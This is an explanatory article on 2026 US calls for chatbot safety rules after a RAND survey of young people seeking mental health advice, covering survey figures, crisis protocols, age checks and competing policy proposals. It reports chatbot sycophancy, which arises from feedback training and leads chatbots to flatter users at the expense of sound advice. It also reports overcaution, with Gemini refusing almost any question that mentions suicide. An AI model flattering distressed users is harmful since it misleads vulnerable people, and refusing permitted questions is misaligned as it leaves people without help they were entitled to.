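# Calls for chatbot safety rules after the 2026 RAND study of young people seeking mental health advice

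## The study, the chatbots and the gap in care

In the summer of 2026, several researchers and doctors in the United States called for binding safety rules on AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. They were responding to a national survey in which about one in five young people reported having asked a chatbot for help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Few of these chatbots began as tools for mental health care. The debate since then has mainly been about which chatbots the rules should cover and how much is known about the good or harm they do to young people.

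### The study and the commentary

Ryan McBain, Jonathan Cantor and colleagues published *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026) in the medical journal JAMA Pediatrics on 1 June 2026. They estimated that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, about 8.2 million people, had at some time asked a chatbot for mental health advice, meaning advice or help with feelings rather than with a diagnosed illness. An earlier survey by the same team had put the share at 13.1%. In the new study, nearly two-thirds of the users had told nobody about it, and 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful. McBain and Cantor work at RAND, a US research organisation, and their co-authors include researchers at Harvard Medical School, Brown University and the MIT Media Lab. The National Institute of Mental Health, a federal agency, supported the work, according to RAND's press release, *Nearly 1 in 5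 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).

In the week the study was published, *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*, by John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, asked Congress to act. Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026), a news digest for health executives, dates the piece to 3 June. On 8 June the online publication Tech Policy Press published *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support*, in which Caroline Figueroa (2026), a doctor who interviews teenagers about their use of AI, wanted policymakers to deal with dependence on chatbots as well as with emergencies. On 2 July STAT, a health news site, published an article by a member of the study team arguing for rules. RAND reposted the opening of that article as *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots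 for Mental Health Help* (2026), referred to below as the RAND commentary.

### Three kinds of chatbot

People use the word "chatbot" for products with quite different purposes, and three kinds matter here.

- A general-purpose chatbot converses on any subject, and its maker did not build it for mental health care. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are examples.
- A companion chatbot has a lasting persona, and its maker built it, or its users have adopted it, for friendship, romance or emotional company. Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters, and Replika belong here.
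- A purpose-built mental health chatbot is one that its maker designs or advertises to relieve psychological problems. Unpacked, from the London company Limbic, is a recent case: an AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, over the telephone while a clinician oversees it.

Most young people use general-purpose chatbots. The evidence for this comes from surveys other than the June study, in which McBain and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Character.AI as examples but did not ask which product respondents had used. *AI Chatbots* (2026), an August report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, collects several of these surveys. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used ChatGPT and 9% had used Character.AI, counting use for any purpose, including homework. The UK's AI Security Institute asked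 specifically about emotional support, and only 5% of the people who had sought it from AI had used a product sold for companionship.

No regulator has approved these general-purpose products as treatment. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices, and whether software counts as a device depends largely on the use its maker intends. OpenAI and Google do not sell ChatGPT and Gemini as therapy. In November 2025 Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, told an advisory committee that the agency had authorized more than 1,200 devices containing AI. None used generative AI, which composes new text or speech, for a mental health condition, according to the FDA minutes. The law firm Steptoe described the same gap in the summer of 2026. Most mental health apps are offered as consumer "wellness" products, which the FDA has neither reviewed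 nor authorized, according to a background paper from the agency.

A 15-year-old who wants to talk at night will find ChatGPT before a product taking the regulated route, such as Limbic's Unpacked. MedTech Dive reported in August 2026 that the FDA had admitted Limbic to a pilot programme in which firms collect data on real patients without first obtaining authorization. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, the patients are on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, and must have clinically significant depression or anxiety.

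Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that, by June 2026, California and New York had rules in force for companion chatbots, Washington and Oregon had passed disclosure requirements, and Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee had banned AI systems designed for mental health treatment. Congress had passed no law specific to chatbots, and JCOTS found that it still had not by August.

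A law's definition of a chatbot determines whether it covers the products young people mostly use. Mills Rodrigo points out that the bans on AI therapy do not cover ChatGPT, no matter how many people confide in it. A law on companion chatbots may not cover ChatGPT either, if the law defines these chatbots by their marketing or has a long list of exemptions. Katie McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

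Sorting chatbots by purpose is also difficult in practice because users do not keep to one purpose. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei, whom Mills Rodrigo interviewed, describes "relational drift", in which someone starts with schoolwork or office tasks and moves on to personal matters because they already use the chatbot for everything else. JCOTS concludes from such evidence that lawmakers gain nothing by separating companion chatbots from other chatbots that people use for company, because the risks come from technology and design features that all of them share. That goes a little too far, since JCOTS itself cites a test in which companion chatbots handled simulated teenage emergencies much worse than general-purpose ones did. The type of chatbot may well be a reason for stricter rules on companions, but it is a poor reason to exempt ChatGPT.

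### Flattery, crisis protocols and age assurance

Three technical terms recur in the calls for rules. The first, sycophancy, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It arises mostly from the way developers train the software. A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has processed vast amounts of text and builds a reply by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Prediction alone produces erratic conversation, so developers train the model further. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate sample answers, and developers adjust the model to make answers like the well-rated ones more likely. But people tend to give good ratings to answers that are warm and take their side, so after many rounds the model agrees more readily than it should, even if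 no one at the company intended it to flatter users.

McBain and colleagues warn that the 92% who found the advice helpful may reflect the chatbots' flattery rather than the quality of the advice. If a girl writes that her friends have all turned against her, a school counsellor would probably ask what happened. A sycophantic chatbot is more likely to sympathise with her for having such disloyal friends, and she may well feel better afterwards. The same warmth can also be useful. JCOTS notes that users may find a chatbot less judgmental than another person and so reflect more freely on their own lives.

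Sources disagree about how much of this is deliberate. Figueroa writes that companies design most major chatbots to keep people engaged as long as possible, often through agreeableness and flattery. JCOTS is more guarded, saying that harmful features can emerge without anyone intending them, but that a company whose revenue depends on engagement may put engagement ahead of safety. The difference matters for policy because developers have every reason to fix sycophancy themselves if it is only a by-product of training, whereas a company that earns money from it may stop only if a law requires it.

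A crisis protocol is a set procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. Software checks the user's messages, and when it finds such a sign, the chatbot gives the details of a crisis service, in the United States usually the 988 telephone and text line. OpenAI, for example, says its automated systems scan for messages involving severe distress or self-harm. Lawmakers disagree about how much more the operator should do. One Virginia bill that JCOTS reviewed would have required an operator to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours, while most state proposals would require only a referral. A protocol can only respond to danger that shows in the text, so it does nothing for a teenager who is never in crisis but gradually stops talking to anyone else. Figueroa is largely worried about that teenager and about emotional dependence, meaning reliance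 on a chatbot for comfort or decisions that is hard to give up or displaces other people.

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age. The weakest is to ask for a date of birth, which a child can invent. A company can also estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI does this with a model based on patterns of use, and gives a restricted version of ChatGPT to people it estimates are under 18. The strictest method is to check an identity document. JCOTS says users can get around many age checks, but tighter ones may mean collecting more personal data about the minors the law is meant to protect.

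Even with a perfect age check, a rule that protects only minors would not apply to half of the users counted in the June study. Respondents aged 18 to 21, the oldest group, used chatbots most, and 24.1% of them had asked for mental health advice. Applying the study's population weights, that comes to about 4.2 million people, all of them legally adults.

### The gap in care

Almost everyone who comments on the study attributes its findings partly to a shortage of care. McBain and colleagues introduce their results with figures on depression, treatment and suicide among American adolescents, and the commentators cite similar ones. These figures come from different federal surveys and measure different things.

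They give the rate of depression among adolescents as 18%. That figure, from the CDC's *Data and Statistics on Children's Mental Health*, is the share of 12- to 17-year-olds surveyed from 2021 to 2023 who reported symptoms of depression in the previous two weeks, whether or not they had been diagnosed. (About 4% of children aged 3 to 17 have a current diagnosis of depression, but that range includes small children, and many young people who meet the criteria are never diagnosed.) Figueroa writes that 40% of teenagers "struggle with depression", which appears to be the CDC's figure for a much looser measure, the share of high school students who felt persistently sad or hopeless at some point in the past year.

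The treatment figure covers a narrower group, teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year. The federal household survey defines this as at least two weeks of depressed mood or lost interest for most of the day, nearly every day, along with other problems such as poor sleep, poor concentration or thoughts of death. In the 2023 data that McBain and colleagues cite, 4 in 10 of these teenagers reported receiving no mental health services. Later figures are similar. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), which runs the survey, reported in *Mental Health Treatment among People Who Had a Mental Health Condition* (2025) that 60.6% received treatment in 2024. SAMHSA (2026) reported 57.7% for 2025, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Treatment here means any counselling, medication or other care during the year, so some of those counted as treated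 may have had very little.

Treatment rates varied widely between groups. Among adolescents with a major depressive episode in 2024, 64.3% of girls received treatment, compared with 51.1% of boys. The share was 67.7% for White adolescents, 53.2% for Hispanic adolescents and 44.7% for Black adolescents.

McBain and colleagues write that 9.5% of high school students reported "ever" attempting suicide, but the CDC's question covers only the past year, so the finding is graver than their wording suggests. SAMHSA's household survey for 2025 puts the past-year rate among 12- to 17-year-olds at 2.9%, or 738,000 adolescents, which is less than a third of the figure from the CDC's school survey. The surveys differ in year and age range, and teenagers may answer such a question differently at home and at school.

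SAMHSA found that major depressive episodes, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among adolescents all fell between 2021 and 2025, as chatbots spread. The share who had a major depressive episode fell from 21% to 15%, according to *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* by The Jed Foundation, a charity for young people's mental health. The foundation also points to a slight rise in suicidal thoughts and attempts in 2025. The need for care is still very large, but growing distress is not an obvious explanation for the growth in chatbot use.

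On these figures, the shortage of care only partly explains why young people use chatbots for mental health advice. About 1.6 million adolescents had a major depressive episode in 2025 and went untreated. The June study implies roughly 4 million chatbot users aged 12 to 17, so even if every one of those untreated adolescents had turned to a chatbot, they would make up well under half of the users. By a broader measure, 20% of adolescents, or around 5 million people, told the CDC that they had unmet mental health care needs. Nobody has shown how far this group overlaps with the chatbot users. McBain and colleagues also found that chatbot use was more common, at 27.7%, among young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health, so many of them use a chatbot in addition to professional help.

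Whyte describes access to care as uneven and often unaffordable, but adolescents who wanted treatment and did not get it most often gave other reasons. According to The Jed Foundation's summary of the 2025 data, 87% thought they should be able to handle the problem on their own, 63% worried about what people would think or say, 57% worried that their information would not stay private and 54% did not expect treatment to help. Adding therapists would not by itself remove those obstacles. A chatbot seems to avoid the embarrassment and exposure, although what a teenager types into it may be much less private than it feels.

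## What the commentators asked for and how they argued

Figueroa, Whyte and the RAND team all accept that chatbots meet a real need, and none wants to keep young people away from chatbots altogether. They want different rules because they disagree about what is most likely to go wrong. Figueroa worries about teenagers who come to rely on a chatbot without ever being in danger. McBain worries mainly about a minority in serious trouble, and Whyte about software that does some of a doctor's work without a doctor's obligations.

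### Dependence without a crisis

Figueroa begins with a 15-year-old boy who had been asking ChatGPT about health symptoms. She asked what he would do without it, and he said he would probably have asked his mother, as he used to about everything, or perhaps gone to a professional. She writes that within a few weeks ChatGPT had become his confidant, but she describes no emergency.

Figueroa thinks lawmakers overlook cases like his. They focus on acute harm, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide or sexually explicit conduct. Her example is the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would make AI companies verify users' ages and would ban AI companions for minors. She calls protecting children crucial but wants equal attention paid to emotional and social dependence. She thinks chatbots are more likely to replace relationships than older technology was, because no earlier tool talked back so persuasively.

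One worry is that a teenager loses the habit of asking people for advice. The other is that a whole generation gets its relationship advice from products that a handful of companies design. As one of her interviewees said, if the servers shut down, "we are just out of luck". Better design might help with the first worry but would do little about the second, because if everyone used a chatbot, even a well-behaved one, a few firms would still shape how teenagers handle quarrels with their friends and parents.

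Figueroa opposes a general ban on teenagers' access because she does not think all use is harmful. Some teenagers told her that they ask a chatbot to explain a friend's or parent's point of view, which keeps arguments from escalating. Above all, she wants the law to require companies to design chatbots that minimise dependence and the replacement of human relationships. She also wants chatbots to sound less certain when they give social advice, and to explicitly encourage users to turn to parents, friends, teachers or mental health professionals. She says a notice that the chatbot is not human would not be enough, because most teenagers already know that. More tentatively, she suggests that policymakers could mandate AI literacy lessons to teach young people which advice to distrust.

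Suppose a boy asks why his best friend has not answered him for three days. A chatbot that followed Figueroa's advice would say that it has heard only one side and cannot know the reason, and it might ask whether he could talk to the friend or to someone at home. Companies could train a chatbot to do this fairly easily, but checking that it reduces dependence would be much harder. A regulator can test a crisis protocol by sending a message that mentions suicide and reading the reply, whereas dependence develops over months and shows mostly in what the user stops doing elsewhere. Figueroa does not propose a measure of dependence, a threshold or an agency to enforce one.

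The June study gives her evidence of how many young people use chatbots for advice, but little evidence that they depend on them. McBain and colleagues asked about use, frequency, helpfulness and disclosure, and fewer than half of the users had sought advice at least monthly. The secrecy they found fits her account somewhat better, though a teenager who tells nobody may be replacing people with a chatbot or may have tried it once and thought it not worth mentioning. Her evidence that chatbots displace parents and friends comes from her own interviews.

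Any rule against dependence faces the problem that the qualities that make a chatbot useful also make it hard to give up. Figueroa told Health Affairs, a health policy journal, in May 2026 that teenagers value chatbots because they are always available, cost nothing and have no waiting list. A company could make its chatbot less habit-forming by making it less available, but that would fail some people who have nobody else to ask.

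### Benchmarks, audits and human review

In the RAND commentary, a member of the study team writes that the rise in use from about 1 in 8 young people to about 1 in 5 in a single year "should end any illusion that this is a speculative problem". The commentary describes AI as already part of the mental health landscape for millions of adolescents, and its headline says that rules are needed to keep them safe. RAND's repost includes only the first two paragraphs, which contain no specific proposals, and refers readers to STAT for the rest.

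Much of this argument depends on the word "problem". The survey clearly shows that many young people use chatbots in this way, but whether this harms them is a separate question. If chatbots help them, a sharp rise in use would be good news.

McBain had described the rules he wanted about three months earlier, on 18 March, in the RAND podcast interview *Youth Are Using Chatbots as Therapists. What Are the Risks?* (2026). The team had then published only the 13.1% figure, so the proposals he made there do not depend on the later rise, and they may differ from those in the STAT article.

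McBain separates safety from quality. He considers safety the easier of the two because its rules can be close to yes-or-no. For example, a chatbot should never help someone attempt suicide and should always refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to the 988 line. Quality is whether the advice helps. McBain says nobody knows how the results would compare if one person with generalised anxiety disorder saw a therapist and another asked ChatGPT or Gemini. Trials of purpose-built mental health chatbots have shown some benefit, but he does not think the findings apply to general-purpose ones.

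The line between safe and unsafe is less clear than this suggests. When McBain's own team asked three chatbots questions about suicide, the chatbots mostly refused to answer the very dangerous ones but differed widely on those that clinicians had rated one level less dangerous. Someone has to decide what the right answer to such a question is before an auditor can mark a chatbot down.

His first proposal, meant to deal with that, was for a scientific body to agree on benchmarks, meaning standard tests with published scoring, and present the results so that children, parents and lawmakers can understand them. Federal and state governments would then regularly audit the companies against reasonable targets. A company that failed would face closer scrutiny or penalties until it improved. He contrasted this with HealthBench, OpenAI's own test, in which clinicians helped set standards for about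 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI reports a score between zero and one, but McBain said he could not tell what a given score meant in practice. He also complained that the company had not reported results for its newest models.

McBain also wants people to step in during a crisis. His model is the dating app Bumble, where an employee can be brought in to judge an abusive message. A chatbot conversation has no second person to report a problem, as there is on a dating app, so software would have to flag the danger. An employee would then have to review the conversation within a set time, and the company might contact the user's parent. McBain admits that this is complicated. Strangers would read some of the most private things a teenager writes, and a teenager who expects the company to call her mother may decide not to mention suicide. Calling a parent would be even harder to justify for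 users aged 18 to 21. Tech Policy Press' *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety*, which also argues for human help in a crisis, acknowledges the conflict between helping someone and monitoring private conversations.

His other two proposals apply to particular users and products. Age checks would let companies restrict what minors can see, limit their time or add safeguards against problematic use. Companies that advertise a product as a mental health aid would have to show in clinical trials that it works better than some alternative, such as having no access to care, and the FDA or a similar body could review the results. McBain would not ask this of OpenAI, because it does not market ChatGPT as a cure for depression. The strictest requirement would therefore apply to products that few young people use. He wants regulators to concentrate on the large general-purpose platforms,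 but through audits rather than trials.

McBain worries less than Figueroa about ordinary use. He has had good answers from chatbots about his own problems, and he says that people with general mental health needs who cannot get care should not be shy about talking to one, as long as it does not replace professionals and friends. Both mention social withdrawal, but McBain counts it among the outlying cases, along with active suicidality and psychosis, while Figueroa expects dependence to affect a large part of a generation. Audits and help for a small group at high risk would deal with most of the harm if McBain is right, but if Figueroa is right, a chatbot could pass all of his safety tests and still do damage.

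### Standards from medicine

Whyte also begins with a 15-year-old, an imagined girl who types questions into a chatbot at two in the morning because she does not want to wake her parents. He thinks well-designed tools could spot early warning signs and guide people toward care. But he wants Congress to hold them to the principles that apply elsewhere in healthcare, and he makes six demands:

1. A chatbot must disclose clearly, within the conversation, that it is a machine, and must never pose as a licensed clinician.
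2. It must not diagnose, suggest conditions such as anxiety or depression, or recommend medication or other treatment. A product that does so should meet the standards for a medical device, including FDA review.
3. Any chatbot used for mental health support must recognise signs of crisis and refer the user to a hotline and to human care. Its design should also reduce emotional dependence.
4. Products that minors use must meet higher standards of safety, testing and transparency, and must carry no advertising in these conversations.
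5. Companies must protect the conversations like clinical data, with strict limits on collection and retention and a clear way to delete them.
6. Developers must track performance after launch, report serious incidents and keep evaluating the effects on users.

Whyte supports his demands with a figure from the June study, but his organisation, the AMA, had settled on most of them before the study came out. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reports that he sent letters on 22 April 2026 to the leaders of the congressional groups on AI and digital health, asking for disclosure, FDA review, crisis detection and limits on advertising. The AMA described those safeguards as a starting point.

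Whyte's second demand, the ban on suggesting conditions, is hard to reconcile with his hope that chatbots will notice early warning signs. A girl who writes that she has slept badly and felt worthless for a month might benefit from learning that these can be symptoms of depression and that a doctor can help. Under a strict reading of the ban, a chatbot could tell her this only if its maker had taken it through FDA review. Without that review, it could still tell her to see a doctor but would have to be vague about why. Lawmakers could resolve this by allowing general information and forbidding diagnoses of individual users, though the two can be hard to tell apart when someone is describing how they feel.

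His demand for disclosure is perhaps the least likely to have much effect. Figueroa thinks most teenagers already know they are talking to a machine, and McBain said a similar requirement in California was not a terrible idea but might not do a great deal. The rule against posing as a clinician could do more, since a user may know she is talking to software and still believe it has professional approval.

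Whyte gives more attention to privacy than Figueroa or McBain does. However, strict limits on retaining conversations could hinder human review and the incident reports he demands, because a company cannot investigate a conversation it has deleted. Weiner (2026), in *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, also emphasises privacy. He regards safe design as the right goal but thinks a comprehensive privacy law and large civil penalties for injuring children are needed first to change the companies' business models.

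### A duty of care

McBain and Whyte list things that companies must do. With a duty of care, Congress would instead set a general obligation and leave companies to work out how to meet it. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026), published on 28 July, defines the duty as an obligation on companies whose products minors widely use to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Nonnecke, policy director at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites the finding that one in five young people seek mental health advice from chatbots.

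Nonnecke starts from existing law, which already requires companies to use reasonable care in designing products. Several parents have sued chatbot developers on that basis, but a court provides a remedy only after someone has been hurt. Congress has legislated before when risks to consumers became widespread and foreseeable, and she cites the laws on motor vehicle and consumer product safety as precedents. She thinks chatbots may be near the same point, because researchers increasingly trace risks to specific design choices, including humanlike personas, simulated relationships and features that maximise engagement. Once a company can foresee a harm, it has a legal reason to guard against it.

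Critics say a duty of care would stifle innovation. Nonnecke replies that safety rules did not destroy the car or toy industries, which she says are worth $1.2 trillion and more than $155 billion a year to the US economy. These figures show that an industry can prosper under regulation, but not what the regulation cost. Her better example is the federal five-star car safety rating, which gave manufacturers a reason to compete. She also rejects the objection that a duty of care would crush small firms, arguing that the standard is reasonableness, so a court would probably expect less of a start-up than of a large company.

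The comparison with cars also shows why a duty of care and public benchmarks would work better together than either would alone. Buyers can compare star ratings because a government agency crash-tests cars in a standard way and publishes the results. McBain complains that chatbots have no equivalent. Without agreed tests, a company would have to guess what a court might later call reasonable, and a parent could not easily show that the company had done too little.

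In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), published on 30 November, Allie Maloney, an analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, called for a duty of care combined with safety evaluations for minors and public reporting of the results. She was responding to the bankruptcy of Character.AI, which filed in October while facing claims that its chatbots had contributed to several teenagers' suicides. Disney had opened the bidding for a licence to the company's technology at $20 million, so the technology will probably outlast the company. The case supports Nonnecke's point about relying on lawsuits, as families with a claim against a bankrupt company may recover little.

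Maloney also argues that voluntary promises are too weak. Google and OpenAI have adopted child safety features but can withdraw them, and she says large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Even if the largest companies keep their promises, teenagers may move to products with fewer safeguards. That is a good reason for a rule that covers the whole market, although foreign or very small developers might escape it too.

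### Whom the proposals protect, and from what

The proposals overlap more on crises than on anything else.

| Source | Whom it would protect | Main concern | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figueroa | Teenagers | Emotional dependence and the loss of human support | Policymakers, through rules on design and education |
| McBain, in the RAND podcast | All users, with extra limits for minors | Suicide, psychosis, severe withdrawal and unproven treatments | A scientific body, government auditors and companies |
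| Whyte | All users, with higher standards for minors | Mishandled crises, diagnosis by software and loss of privacy | Congress, the FDA and developers |
| Nonnecke and Americans for Responsible Innovation | Minors | Any foreseeable harm from a chatbot's design | Congress, then companies and the courts |
| McBain and colleagues, in the study itself | Young people aged 12 to 21 | Use that parents and clinicians do not know about | Parents and clinicians |

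The largest practical difference between the proposals is which ages they cover. A duty of care toward minors would leave out 18- to 21-year-olds, although the study that Nonnecke cited found use more common among them than among younger teenagers. Figueroa also cites about 8 million users but writes almost entirely about teenagers. The psychiatrist Jodi Halpern, whom Advisory Board quotes, describes the whole period from the early teens to the early 20s as one in which people readily form very intense attachments, which is a reason to include young adults. McBain's audits and most of Whyte's demands would cover young adults because they apply to the product whatever the user's age.

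The proposals also differ in who decides what companies may not do. Under Whyte's approach, lawmakers would list most of the forbidden conduct in advance. Companies would then know what to avoid, but lawmakers might have to amend the list as products changed. A duty of care could cover a danger that nobody had thought of when Congress passed the law, but its meaning would be uncertain for years while courts interpreted it. Figueroa does not say which approach she would prefer.

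### From widespread use to a case for rules

The study that prompted these calls does not itself call for safety rules such as audits, age limits or penalties. McBain and colleagues conclude that parents and clinicians should discuss chatbot use with young people, to promote safety, realistic expectations and links to evidence-based care. In the passages that Psychiatric News' *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* quotes, they add that private use carries risks if young people tell no professional or trusted adult about it. Researchers often leave policy recommendations out of a journal article and argue for them elsewhere, so the omission does not contradict the calls for rules. But anyone who argues for binding rules needs evidence beyond the survey.

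The full argument needs four premises:

- Use is common and growing.
- The answers are unsafe or foster dependence, at least for some users.
- Companies will not fix this unaided.
- Rules would prevent more harm than they cause.

The survey supports the claim about use well. The rate of growth is less certain, because the two surveys were only about nine months apart and the second also asked about feeling stressed. This uncertainty matters little, because even the earlier figure of 13.1% represented millions of young people.

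The RAND study provides almost no evidence that the answers are unsafe. The respondents did not report what the chatbots had told them, and their high ratings for helpfulness, taken at face value, suggest the answers were safe. Estimating the scale of any harm requires the rate of harm as well as the number of users. If one in 10,000 of the 8.2 million users came to serious harm through a chatbot's answers, that would be 820 people, while a rate of one in a million would mean about eight. The same calculation applies to benefits. If chatbots led one user in a hundred to get help they would otherwise have missed, 82,000 young people would gain. All three rates are invented for illustration.

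Official reviewers are cautious about this premise. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises members of Congress, calls the science on chatbots and mental health complex and refers to harms "allegedly linked" to their use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, opens its *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026 with the RAND figure and lists both potential harm and unproven effectiveness among the challenges. These are separate problems, because a chatbot that has not been shown to relieve depression may still be harmless, and one that usually helps may fail badly in an emergency. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* warns that safety findings soon go out of date because developers update general-purpose models so fast. McBain said in March that his team was building a system to run its tests on new models as soon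 as they came out.

The record is mixed on what companies will do on their own. JCOTS concludes from the history of social media that voluntary commitments have been largely ineffective against harm. Maloney points to the financial incentive, citing leaked documents in which Meta was training chatbots to message users first to bring them back. But McBain found companies receptive when his team shared its results on suicide questions, and OpenAI has since tried to make its product safer by introducing ChatGPT for Teens. Experts consulted in August for Bonifacic's (2026) *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* said the company must first prove it can be trusted. In October Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews products for children, rated the new version an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to help. McBain also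 noted that lawsuits and press coverage were already putting pressure on the industry, so OpenAI was not acting entirely on its own.

The commentators say least about whether rules could do harm. Nonnecke considers the cost to companies, but rules can also harm users. In McBain's test, Gemini refused almost any question containing the word "suicide", even one about which state had the highest rate. A company facing penalties might well decide that refusing is safest, and a teenager with no other source of help would then get a hotline number in reply to everything. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that some bills before legislatures could cut children off from useful tools. Figueroa avoids part of this danger by rejecting a ban, and McBain calls a complete ban on therapeutic decisions by AI severe, since the technology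 may show large benefits within a few years.

The proposals depend on the four premises to different degrees. McBain's case for benchmarks does not require proof that chatbots are harmful, because he treats the lack of knowledge as a fault in itself when millions of people already rely on the products. JCOTS similarly argues that missing public data delayed action on social media, so legislators should act on visible risks while the science develops. Widespread use and uncertainty are enough to justify asking companies to publish test results, which would have little downside for users. Figueroa's mandate requires evidence that certain designs cause dependence and that changing them reduces it. Whyte's ban on mentioning depression needs the most support, since it would withhold information that is often accurate and could lead someone to a doctor.

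## How many young people ask chatbots for help, in surveys and interviews

The figures of 13.1% and 19.2% come from two surveys that McBain's team ran in 2025. Together they are strong evidence that millions of young Americans have asked a chatbot for help with their feelings. They are weaker evidence of how fast the practice is growing, because the team changed several things between surveys. Most of the evidence on whether chatbots replace parents, friends or therapists comes from other surveys and from Figueroa's interviews.

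### How the RAND team counted users

*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first survey, which ran in February and March 2025. The team invited 2,125 people aged 12 to 21, and 1,058 answered. For the second survey, in November 2025, the team invited 1,727 people, and 1,009 answered. Both surveys drew on panels, standing groups of people who regularly fill in questionnaires. These panels recruit from random samples of US households, so they represent the population much better than a web poll that anyone can join. In the second survey, minors took part through an adult panel member in their household, who had to consent first.

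In both surveys, the team weighted the answers so that respondents from underrepresented groups counted for more. In the first survey, only 147 respondents, about 14% of the sample, were aged 18 to 21, but after weighting they made up 37% of the total. The team had the least data on this age group, which uses chatbots most, and McBain and colleagues advised readers to treat the results for 18- to 21-year-olds with caution.

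In the first survey, the team asked whether respondents had ever sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. They kept the wording simple because a 12-year-old may not know what "mental health" covers. Respondents could answer yes if they had asked a single question before a maths exam or had spent months in nightly conversations about despair.

| | First survey | Second survey |
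|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | February to March 2025 | November 2025 |
| Respondents | 1,058 of 2,125 invited (49.8%) | 1,009 of 1,727 invited (58.4%) |
| Panels | RAND's American Life Panel and Ipsos' KnowledgePanel | RAND's American Life Panel |
| Feelings named | Sad, angry, nervous | Sad, angry, nervous, stressed |
| Products named as examples | ChatGPT, Gemini, My AI | ChatGPT, Gemini, My AI, Character.AI, Meta AI |
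| Had ever asked for such advice | 13.1% (5.4 million) | 19.2% (8.2 million) |
| The same, ages 18 to 21 | 22.2% | 24.1% |
| Users who asked at least monthly | 65.5% | 42.8% |
| Users who found it somewhat or very helpful | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| Users who had told nobody | Not asked | 63.3% |

Many of those invited did not answer, and they may differ from those who did. People who like chatbots may be more willing to complete an online questionnaire about them. But even a fairly large bias of this kind would not change the general picture. If the people who ignored the November invitation had used chatbots for advice at half the rate of those who answered, the true figure would be about 15%, or 6.5 million people.

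### Who asks, and how often

In the second survey, 25.0% of females had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and the published totals imply that about 14% of males had. McBain and colleagues also calculated adjusted odds ratios, which compare two groups while holding the other listed characteristics constant. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so if the interval includes 1, the survey did not detect a difference.

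| Group | Compared with | Odds ratio for ever asking (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Female | Male | 2.10 (1.36 to 3.23) |
| Aged 15 to 17 | Aged 12 to 14 | 2.84 (1.53 to 5.28) |
| Aged 18 to 21 | Aged 12 to 14 | 3.65 (1.98 to 6.74) |
| Black | White | 0.79 (0.40 to 1.55) |
| Hispanic | White | 1.27 (0.75 to 2.15) |
| Other race or ethnicity | White | 2.50 (1.22 to 5.13) |
| Spoke to a physician about mental health in past six months | Did not | 1.89 (1.18 to 3.03) |
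| Lives in a metropolitan area | Does not | 1.09 (0.57 to 2.08) |

The differences by sex and age are fairly reliable, but the comparison between city and country is less informative. Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, quotes study co-author Hao Yu as saying that chatbots have advantages for people in rural areas with few professionals. If rural teenagers were turning to chatbots for that reason, one might expect them to use chatbots more than others do. The survey found no sign of this, but only 133 respondents lived outside metropolitan areas, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

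Results for small groups of users are even less reliable. In the first survey, Black respondents were much less likely than White respondents to call the advice helpful (odds ratio 0.15, interval 0.04 to 0.65), which the team thought might reflect gaps in the chatbots' cultural competence. The second survey did not reproduce this finding. Its 16 Black users all gave the same answer, which was almost certainly "helpful", since 92% of all users said the advice was.

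The second paper adds that Black users in the same group were "over 5 times more likely" than White users to ask at least monthly. The figure is an odds ratio of 5.45 (interval 1.44 to 20.66), which doesn't mean that Black users were 5.45 times as likely to ask. If 35% of White users asked at least monthly, this ratio would put Black users at about 75%, roughly double. McBain and colleagues say that the sample for this analysis was small and call for follow-up research.

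In the second survey, 57% of users said they "hardly ever" asked for advice, while 26.3% chose monthly, 10.8% weekly and 5.8% daily. Applied to the 8.2 million, that is about 1.4 million young people who ask at least weekly, including fewer than half a million who ask daily. The daily figure is based on only about a dozen respondents, so it could be far off. These smaller numbers are still a better starting point than the full 8.2 million for anyone worried about emotional dependence, because a person who hardly ever asks a chatbot for advice is unlikely to depend on it for comfort.

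The 92% figure for helpfulness combines the two-thirds of users who called the advice "somewhat helpful" with the only a quarter who called it "very helpful". The remaining option was "not helpful". Someone who got a bland but harmless reply would probably choose "somewhat helpful", and so might someone who merely enjoyed being agreed with.

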